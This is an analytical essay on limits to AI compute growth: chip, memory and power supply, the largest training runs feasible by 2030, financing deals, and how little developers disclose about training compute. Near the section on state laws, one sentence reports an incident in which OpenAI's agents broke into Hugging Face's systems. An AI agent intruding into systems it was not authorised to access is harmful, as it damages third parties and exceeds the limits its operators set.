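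Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how easily researchers can replace chips depended on how they measured research compute. When they counted it in plain FLOP, the elasticity of substitution was about 2.6, which means companies could fairly easily make up for fewer chips with more researchers. When they instead assumed that useful experiments must be close in size to the frontier models of the day, and counted how many each company could run, the elasticity fell to about zero, which means extra researchers could barely make up for missing chips. The data cover only four companies, too few to show which version is right. DeepSeek's record favours the first, because it developed several influential methods with a fraction of its rivals' chips. No Chinese developer has taken the overall lead since 2023, which fits the second, though a lack of money would have had the same result.

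## How much larger could training runs become before supply stops them?

By about 2030, the world's chip factories and power supply could probably support a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is around 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-4 and 140 to 290 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The leading developers have grown quickly partly because they started with a small share of the world's chips. They can keep raising that share for perhaps three to five more years, though a lack of money may slow them sooner.

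### How much of the supply do they already use?

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into numbers of chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, counting its share of the server and other equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts per chip but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so the same power could run GB200s equivalent to 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling each year, which gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and rental prices, which came to 1.64 million.

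The other estimates are weaker. Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. Google and Meta do not say how they divide their chips between their AI laboratories and other work, such as choosing which adverts to show.

Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but not all were running yet. About 16 million were in use if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. On those totals, OpenAI had 11 to 15% of the computing power in use, close to the 10 to 15% that Epoch AI published in May 2026. Epoch AI also thought the five developers together probably used less than half. Its later medians put their share at 38% with three months for installation and 51% with six, so a share below half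 is likely but not certain.

A developer with a ninth of the world's chips can expand by a tenth if other users give up little more than 1% of the total, and some of them usually will for enough money. But other companies own the chips and have already promised them to someone. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Developers mostly rent from such companies on long contracts, so a developer that needs chips this month may find none available. Price, contracts and delivery times therefore limit a developer long before world output does. For example, the hourly cost of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

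### When does the slack run out?

Epoch AI gives an example in which two firms together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

Supply would limit the two firms before they owned all the world's chips, because the chips they add each year must come from that year's production. Suppose the world starts with 100 chips and adds 200 in the first year. The two firms go from 20 chips to 80, so they need 60 of the 200 new chips.

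| Year | The firms' share of all chips at the start | Share of the year's new chips they need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 27% | 40% |
| 3 | 36% | 53% |
| 4 | 47% | 71% |
| 5 | 63% | 95% |
| 6 | 84% | 126% |

In the sixth year they would need more chips than the world makes. They would probably have to slow down well before that, since other developers, cloud customers and governments want chips too.

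These growth rates rest on only a year or two of data. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and the world's roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI expects to have at least 10 gigawatts of power capacity in 2027. If it has 12, that capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, and its computing power about 3.5-fold, because each new generation of chips does more computation per watt.

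World supply may also grow more slowly than in the example. According to Epoch AI, new chip capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the world's total grew 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the two firms would need slightly more than all the new chips by the third year.

### Packaging, memory and processors

Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. By the same estimate, they took only about 12% of the advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut processors.

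These percentages are approximate. Epoch AI inferred the number of accelerators mostly from the companies' revenue, multiplied it by the parts in each, and divided by the estimated world supply. It used analysts' figures for packaging supply, because TSMC doesn't publish its capacity, and statements by the memory maker Micron for the size of the memory market. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives slightly lower figures, 80 to 85% for packaging after packaging became easier to get in 2025 and about 11% for processors.

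The 90% would be high even in a glut, because almost nobody outside AI uses these kinds of packaging and memory, so it doesn't prove there is a bottleneck, although people often cite it as proof. Order books and prices are better evidence. The 12% is more informative than the 90%, since it means AI companies could get more processors in 2025 by outbidding makers of phones and laptops.

Packaging was the tightest limit in late 2024 and early 2025. Using the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, TSMC could package about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) projected 100,000 for the end of 2026. At that level, packaging capacity would grow 1.4-fold in 2026, down from 2.6-fold in 2024, although each new generation of chips provides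 more computing power per wafer.

Packaging still causes some shortages. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that packaging constraints apparently led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 TPU production from four million chips to three million. Even so, Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, shipped about 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips were equivalent to two million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total.

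Memory became the main problem during 2025. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory have sold nearly everything they can produce, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. The chief executive of SK Hynix, the leading supplier, has said it could continue until 2030. The makers can convert production lines from ordinary memory, but high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte. Newer accelerators also need more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 in the original H100.

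Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that shortages of materials and components early in the supply chain do more harm than price increases. Many of these inputs come from one company or country. Each is a small part of the final product's cost, so a higher price hardly matters, but nobody can make the product without it. The argument applies better to gallium, a metal refined almost entirely in one country, than to memory, which makes up about two thirds of the cost of an accelerator's components.

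Processors are now scarce as well. CNAS reports that TSMC was using around 70% of its 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025 and over 100% by the end of the year, partly by postponing maintenance. The newest accelerators use this process, so AI's 12% share of all advanced wafers is a poor guide to how much 3-nanometre capacity is left. AI companies could still outbid phone makers for some of the other advanced wafers. But if AI's use of advanced wafers doubled every year and total output stayed the same, AI would be using nearly all of them after three years.

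TSMC can't add much capacity quickly, because a new factory takes two to four years to build. In April 2026 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, suggested that supply would meet demand in 2027. By October the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026). TSMC also said that its capacity had historically grown by 5 to 10% a year. Its revenue is rising much faster, with growth of 44% forecast for 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026), but revenue also grows when TSMC raises prices or sells more of its most advanced wafers.

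TSMC is now building much faster than it used to. The Chinese journalist 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that it has nearly 25 construction projects under way and is investing $60 to $64 billion in 2026. An additional 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan should start volume production in the first half of 2028.

Much of today's shortage exists because TSMC and the memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022. They had reason to be careful, since repeated gluts had bankrupted all but three of the more than 20 significant memory producers of the 1990s. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, has said of AI demand, "I'm also very nervous about it." Chipmakers build factories only when they believe customers will still be paying years later, so doubts about the AI companies' finances can lead to a chip shortage.

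### Chips or electricity?

CNAS found that electric power for data centres most often limited AI companies' growth in 2024 and 2025, and that chip production became the more common limit in 2026. CNAS has a reason to emphasise scarcity, because it uses the shortage to argue against selling chips to China, but executives at many companies have described the same change. Wei said in January 2026 that TSMC's customers had told him to worry about silicon and leave the other problems to them. In February, Altman said that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was chips again.

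TSMC sent staff to the United States to check power supplies and data-centre construction, and in October it said it still expected demand to exceed supply after allowing for both, 박 reports. TSMC had a motive to sound confident, since chip shares were falling that day over worries about AI spending. But it also had reason to be careful, because overestimating demand would leave it with idle factories.

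The main limit differs between companies. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives complained about chips a few months later. The two limits also affect each other. A company that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips, and chipmakers then build fewer factories. If the power arrives early, there are too few chips to use it.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single data-centre site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

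### How large a run is possible by 2030?

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that would be technically possible by 2030 if a developer were willing to pay for it. It made a separate estimate for each of several limits. The last column of the table divides each estimate by GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Limit | Largest run (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site, 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 500 to 15,000 |
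| Power across many sites, 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays as data pass through a very large model | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, was likely to be feasible, and that power would probably stop further growth first, followed by chip production. Its median estimate for the limit set by chips alone was 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 45,000 times GPT-4. Some summaries of the evidence give 100,000 times, based on chip production, which is about twice that median and ten times Epoch AI's overall estimate.

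The power requirement comes from scaling up a known model:

1. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 megawatts.
2. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times larger.
3. By 2030, chips should do four times as much work per watt. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic doubles that, and letting the run last three times as long cuts the power needed to a third. Together these reduce the requirement by a factor of 24.
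4. The run therefore needs about 200 times Llama's power, or around 6 gigawatts.

To see whether anyone could get 6 gigawatts, Epoch AI assumed that American data centre capacity would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030 and that 30 of those 90 would be available for AI. A company with a third of the AI capacity could then put 8 gigawatts into one training run by using 80% of its share.

The same run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalent chips running for five to six months, at 35% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's output, chipmakers would have to produce about 100 million for it to get that many. In Epoch AI's median projection, a single developer could put 100 million into one run, about five times as many as this run needs.

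Events since 2024 broadly support the projection, which assumed that the largest runs would keep growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, starting from Llama 3.1 in July 2024, the largest run would reach about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP by September 2026, which is at the bottom of the range estimated for Astra. OpenAI forecasts that it will have at least 10 gigawatts in 2027, three years before the projection requires 6, though this power would be spread over many sites and partly used to serve users. However, Epoch AI expected power to run short before chips, and in 2026 chips ran short first.

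Epoch AI's assumption that a developer would use 80% of its compute for one run is the one most likely to be wrong. OpenAI trained Astra on the equivalent of about a seventh of the chips it had at the end of 2025. If developers keep to a seventh, Epoch AI's median estimate of the largest run that chip production allows falls from 9 × 10²⁹ to 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or about 8,000 times GPT-4. Developers could use a larger share, but they would have to turn away users and stop experiments.

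### Who would pay for it?

Lenders recently committed $34.5 billion to Anthropic for more than a gigawatt of Google TPUs, which would be about a million H100-equivalents at the average efficiency of Google's recent chips. At that price, 20 million H100-equivalents would cost up to $690 billion. If compute per dollar improves by 30% a year, that would fall to about $240 billion by 2030. The developer would probably rent the hardware instead of buying it, and could use it for other work after the run.

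In an August 2026 article for Epoch AI, Campbell Hutcheson examined how Anthropic raised this money. When Anthropic announced its plan to spend $50 billion on American infrastructure in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Anthropic did not have to supply the $50 billion itself. A separate company borrows the $34.5 billion in stages, buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. Five other projects have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with a combined 1.43 gigawatts, which Anthropic will use through the cloud company Fluidstack.

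Broadcom and Google, which both profit when developers use more TPUs, carry part of the risk. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover losses of up to $29 billion on $30 billion of the chip loans. Google gives similar support if Fluidstack stops paying rent on the data centres. Another $4.5 billion of chip loans lacks Broadcom's protection. Lenders charged 8.5% interest on that debt, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt, partly because it will be repaid last.

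Hutcheson's view that financing is not the immediate limit seems right for 2026, since lenders made many of these commitments before Anthropic's revenue took off. The borrowing is weaker evidence about 2030. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which would cost nearly $700 billion at the first deal's price. Broadcom's guarantee would be worth less at that scale, because a slump that stopped AI companies from paying would also hurt Broadcom's sales.

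The industry is closer to its limits than any one developer. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. It also projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep expanding.

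Spending can't keep pace with fourfold annual growth in compute for long. If a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, buying four times as much takes about three times the money. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would pass $3 trillion in 2028 and $9 trillion in 2029, and reach about $29 trillion in 2030, close to the GDP of the United States. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

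Training runs could still grow a great deal even if spending on chips stopped rising. The world added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and would add about 33 million in 2026 at the recent growth rate. If annual spending then stayed flat but bought 30% more compute each year, the world would have about 225 million by the end of 2029, ignoring chips that wear out. A developer with 10 to 15% of them would have 23 to 34 million. That is enough for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but the run would occupy most of the company's hardware for months. A run on a seventh of its chips could reach about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 2,000 times GPT-4's compute and roughly 30 to 60 times Astra's.

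### How much would a slowdown delay better models?

Epoch AI does not expect progress to hit a "wall" if compute growth slows around 2029. Even with flat spending, developers would keep adding chips for years, the chips would improve, and researchers could still find better methods.

The size of the delay depends mostly on those methods. If algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling every eight months, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for the years up to 2023, and training compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. If growth in training compute slows to 2.5-fold a year, effective compute grows about sevenfold a year, and an advance that would have taken four years takes five. At 1.5-fold a year, the same advance takes nearly seven years.

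Those figures assume that researchers find new methods just as quickly when they have fewer chips for experiments. If the slowdown in compute also halved the pace of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency doubled only every 16 months, the four-year advance would take more than ten years. But AI systems that do more of the research could shorten the delay, provided they don't need many more chips to test their ideas.

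## Why can outsiders not settle the question?

OpenAI and Microsoft have the records that would show whether chip supply held back GPT-4, but OpenAI chose not to share its own when it released the model. Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* quotes the company's refusal to describe its "hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method". OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models.

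Competition seems to have mattered more than safety. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company was keeping quiet primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and it did not want rivals to copy its work quickly. He treated safety mostly as a reason for secrecy in the future, when models might be able to do serious harm.

Patel and Wong dismissed the safety argument. They wrote that OpenAI was hiding the design because other companies could replicate it, and they expected at least eight developers, from Google to Baidu, to match GPT-4 soon. Sutskever had told Fortune something close to this four months earlier, although they presented it as a correction. The forecast was partly right, since Google, Anthropic and Meta had comparable models within about a year.

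Critics objected that nobody could check OpenAI's work. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice that she could not rely on results she was unable to verify or replicate, and that OpenAI had hidden the environmental cost. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, asked how outside researchers could suggest fixes for a model whose workings they did not know. Ben Schmidt of Nomic, another AI company, suspected that OpenAI hid the training data partly to make copyright lawsuits harder. None of them asked about chip supply, but disclosing the electricity used in training would have helped answer that question too, because outsiders could have used it to estimate how many chips ran and for how long.

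The argument for secrecy is that a good design takes much more work to find than to copy. Sutskever told The Verge that GPT-4 had taken almost everyone at OpenAI a very long time to produce, and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. This is a good reason to hide the design and the data, but a weaker reason to hide the number of chips, from which a rival could learn how many to order but not how to use them. The leak revealed that number four months after GPT-4's release, and most rivals needed another 7 to 13 months to train a model on that scale. The argument also gets weaker with time. GPT-4's hardware is now several generations old, and OpenAI still has not described it.

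### Four missing facts

Outsiders cannot tell whether a chip shortage delayed GPT-4 or made it smaller because they do not know how large a training run OpenAI first planned, when chips were ordered and delivered, how the chips were divided between different kinds of work, or which runs were cancelled or cut short. An executive at OpenAI or Microsoft could probably find out quickly.

Outsiders cannot tell from the finished model whether a hardware shortage limited GPT-4's training run. OpenAI may have planned a hundredfold increase over GPT-3 and stopped at the leaked figure of 68 times because other teams needed the machine. Or perhaps it never planned a longer run, and "100x" was only a rough figure.

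The delivery dates would help to show whether OpenAI was waiting for chips or for its own software. Suppose Nvidia delivered the last 10,000 chips in January 2022, six months late, and OpenAI's software had been ready since the summer. The shortage would then have delayed OpenAI by about half a year. But if every chip had arrived by August 2021 and sat unused until the software was ready, the shortage would have caused no delay. Invoices alone could not settle this, because one would also need to know when the software worked.

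OpenAI's final training runs accounted for about a tenth of its spending on research and training compute in 2024. A company with plenty of chips might spend its money this way because larger final runs would not have improved its models enough to be worthwhile, but so might a company that was desperately short of chips for experiments. To tell which was true of OpenAI, outsiders would need to know which experiments its researchers had asked for and been refused.

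Cancelled runs are the hardest to find out about, because outsiders mostly see the models that developers release. In the nearly two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, for example, OpenAI could have begun a larger model and abandoned it because the chips it expected did not arrive. It could also have abandoned one because the early results were poor, or never begun one, and outsiders cannot tell which from the release dates.

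### Who benefits from a shortage?

Because the records are closed, most of the evidence comes from people who have something to sell or a policy to defend. Developers raising money have reason to exaggerate the shortage, because investors may then believe that more money would lead directly to better models. The same developers have reason to understate it to customers, who may not want to depend on a company that can't get hardware.

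Chip sellers, too, have reasons both to exaggerate shortages and to play them down. Buyers who fear missing out order earlier and haggle less, but buyers who give up on getting chips may turn to a competitor. When Nvidia's Charlie Boyle said in 2023 that the company was "building plenty", he may have been trying to reassure this second group. Export rules have given Nvidia another reason to play down shortages. Since January 2026 it has had to certify that its sales to China will not delay American orders, which is harder to do if it has recently said publicly that chips are scarce.

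Analysts who sell research are probably biased more towards precise figures than towards either answer. SemiAnalysis put its hardware figures for GPT-4 in the subscriber-only part of its article, and subscribers are more likely to pay for "25,000 A100s" than for "somewhere between 15,000 and 40,000". But some subscribers work in the chip industry and would notice a bad mistake, so the newsletter would risk its reputation by publishing one.

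Supporters of export controls tend to argue that access to chips determines who leads in AI and that American companies don't have enough of them. Both points strengthen the case against selling chips to China. Opponents can use DeepSeek to argue that clever engineering makes up for missing chips, so controls cost American companies sales and achieve little. Neither side has much reason to emphasize that hardware may have mattered a great deal for one model and hardly at all for another.

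Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. A member of the GPT-4.5 team made one by saying that data had become more of a limit than compute, while OpenAI was raising enormous sums to buy compute. DeepSeek made another when it admitted that one of its models knew less about the world because it had used fewer FLOP, although that admission also serves as a complaint about export controls.

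### How disclosure has changed

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores developers every year on how much they reveal. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024) lists seven questions about compute, energy and environmental effects. For GPT-4, OpenAI got a point on only one, for naming Microsoft as the owner of the hardware.

The other points would not have been hard to earn. CRFM asked for training compute and the number of chips to only one significant figure, so "2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 30,000 A100s" would have earned both. Even that rough answer would have helped outsiders, because a total that rounds to 2 × 10²⁵ lies between 1.5 and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas the possible errors in the leak allow a sixfold range.

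Disclosure has got worse since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training compute was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gives the 2025 average as 41, which is still four points higher than in 2023. Scores varied widely, with IBM at 95.

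Part of the fall in scores comes from changes in the index. In 2025, CRFM made several questions harder and scored some companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each one chooses to prioritise openness. No industry-wide pressure pushes them all in the same direction.

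The record for individual models is just as incomplete. Among GPT-4 and the first six Western models to approach or exceed its training compute, only Inflection-2 and Llama 3.1 had enough published information to calculate total training compute. Epoch AI had to estimate the other five. OpenAI and xAI have published no total for GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 or GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek has been more open about its hardware than the leading American developers, though it has far fewer chips than any of them.

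### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring the missing figure. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the estimate for GPT-4, is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also record the model's training compute, training time and energy use, and give the records to the Commission's AI Office on request.

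The public sees very little of this information because officials must protect trade secrets. The list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires the Commission to publish would show that a model had passed the threshold but not by how much. The obligations began in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Even a complete file on GPT-4 would cover only the training run that OpenAI carried out, not whether it had wanted a larger one.

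A proposed American rule would also have required developers to report some of their plans to the government. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, along with clusters whose peak speed exceeded 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which takes about 100,000 H100s. The Commerce Department then proposed quarterly reports that would include runs and clusters planned for the next six months. Officials could have compared a company's plans with what it did, although a company that expected to have too few chips might have planned a smaller run from the start. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, and the reports would have been confidential anyway.

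State laws focus on safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest must publish a safety framework, and all must report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, but they don't have to publish their training compute. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold.

Developers may now be training leading models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said the rules had already failed to cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into that company's systems, because of this threshold. This seems to imply that the model involved was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP,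 but McCandlish also said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June.

### Courtrooms, share sales and satellites

Courts and securities regulators can obtain numbers that reporters cannot. In May 2026 Greg Brockman testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. He said OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing power that year, up from about $30 million in 2017 (Reuters, 2026). That implies average growth by a factor of about 2.3 a year.

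Brockman gave those figures in court, which makes them more credible than a remark in an interview. But he had an interest in giving large figures, since they suggest that a charity could not have paid for OpenAI's research. The figures are also only totals, so they do not show how much went to training, or how much more OpenAI would have spent if it could have found the chips. Spending is an imperfect measure of hardware too, because higher rental prices increase the bill without adding chips.

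The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its share sale goes further, breaking down the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third was for serving customers. In the same period, Anthropic was rationing its heaviest users. It could have moved chips from research to service if it had considered research less important, so the filing supports the view that developers protect research in a shortage and restrict users instead. However, research and development includes both experiments and final training runs, so the split does not show how large the final runs were.

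Anthropic also warned investors that its ability to train frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as Forlini reports. This is weak evidence of a shortage, because lawyers put every risk they can think of into a prospectus. Investors can sue over any the company leaves out.

Anthropic's contracts are more informative, although published totals differ. Forlini's total of $542 to $567 billion leaves out $120.5 billion of deals with SpaceX and $125.2 billion of lease payments for Anthropic's own data centres. Adding them gives about $800 billion, which is Mowshowitz's figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the total at $900.9 billion by 10 November, including some obligations that are not for computing.

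Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is less than twice Anthropic's annual rate of compute spending that summer, yet *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that its spending has been quadrupling annually. Anthropic may have failed to find more capacity for the coming year, but it may equally expect slower growth or intend to sign more contracts as it goes. A company whose spending quadruples in a year is clearly getting chips, but it could still have wanted more than it got.

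Satellite images are useful because analysts can get them without a company's consent. They show when a data centre is built, how much cooling equipment it has and whether it has a substation, which lets an analyst estimate how much power it could use. They can also help explain a delay. For example, if the building still has no roof in March, construction rather than chip supply held up a training run planned there for April.

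Once the roof is on, the images cannot show whether the racks inside are full, which company is using them, or whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. Even a reliable power figure leaves the amount of computing uncertain, because newer chips do much more work per watt than older ones.

### What Anthropic revealed in December 2026

Some developers have begun to publish more, mainly because they want to agree on ways to slow the development of dangerous systems. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the prediction error after pre-training for the company's models from GPT-3.5 onward. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, replied with the same curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

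Outsiders can't easily work out FLOP from these curves. A model's error falls when its developer uses more compute or finds better methods, and the two companies measure error on different texts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an estimate that OpenAI's error has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Perhaps OpenAI's new site in Texas gave it enough chips in one place for much larger runs, in which case hardware had been holding it back. But better training methods could have produced the same curve.

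McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, under five times the estimate for GPT-4, and that outsiders generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic needed. For example, a guess of 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which assumes that Anthropic put a fifth of its chips into one run, is at least seven times too high for most of these models. At 35% utilisation, about 35,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 95 days. Those chips would provide 3% of the computing power that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

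The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more without making the statement false. McCandlish also had an incentive to give a low number. He credited recent progress largely to better algorithms and said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, a claim that could appeal to investors during a share sale. But he admitted that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively, and he supported a lower legal threshold that would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers.

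For most of its 2026 models, then, Anthropic cannot have lacked the chips for a larger final run. It may have kept the runs small because its methods made larger ones unnecessary, or because it needed the other 97% of its hardware for experiments and customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September, proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, which would help show which explanation is right. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic's early figures for one week of July were about 6% of research compute for safety work and about 12% for research done by AI, but neither percentage shows how much compute went to final training runs.

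Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company, but access does not guarantee that the public will learn more. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had a high level of access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. It adds that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it.
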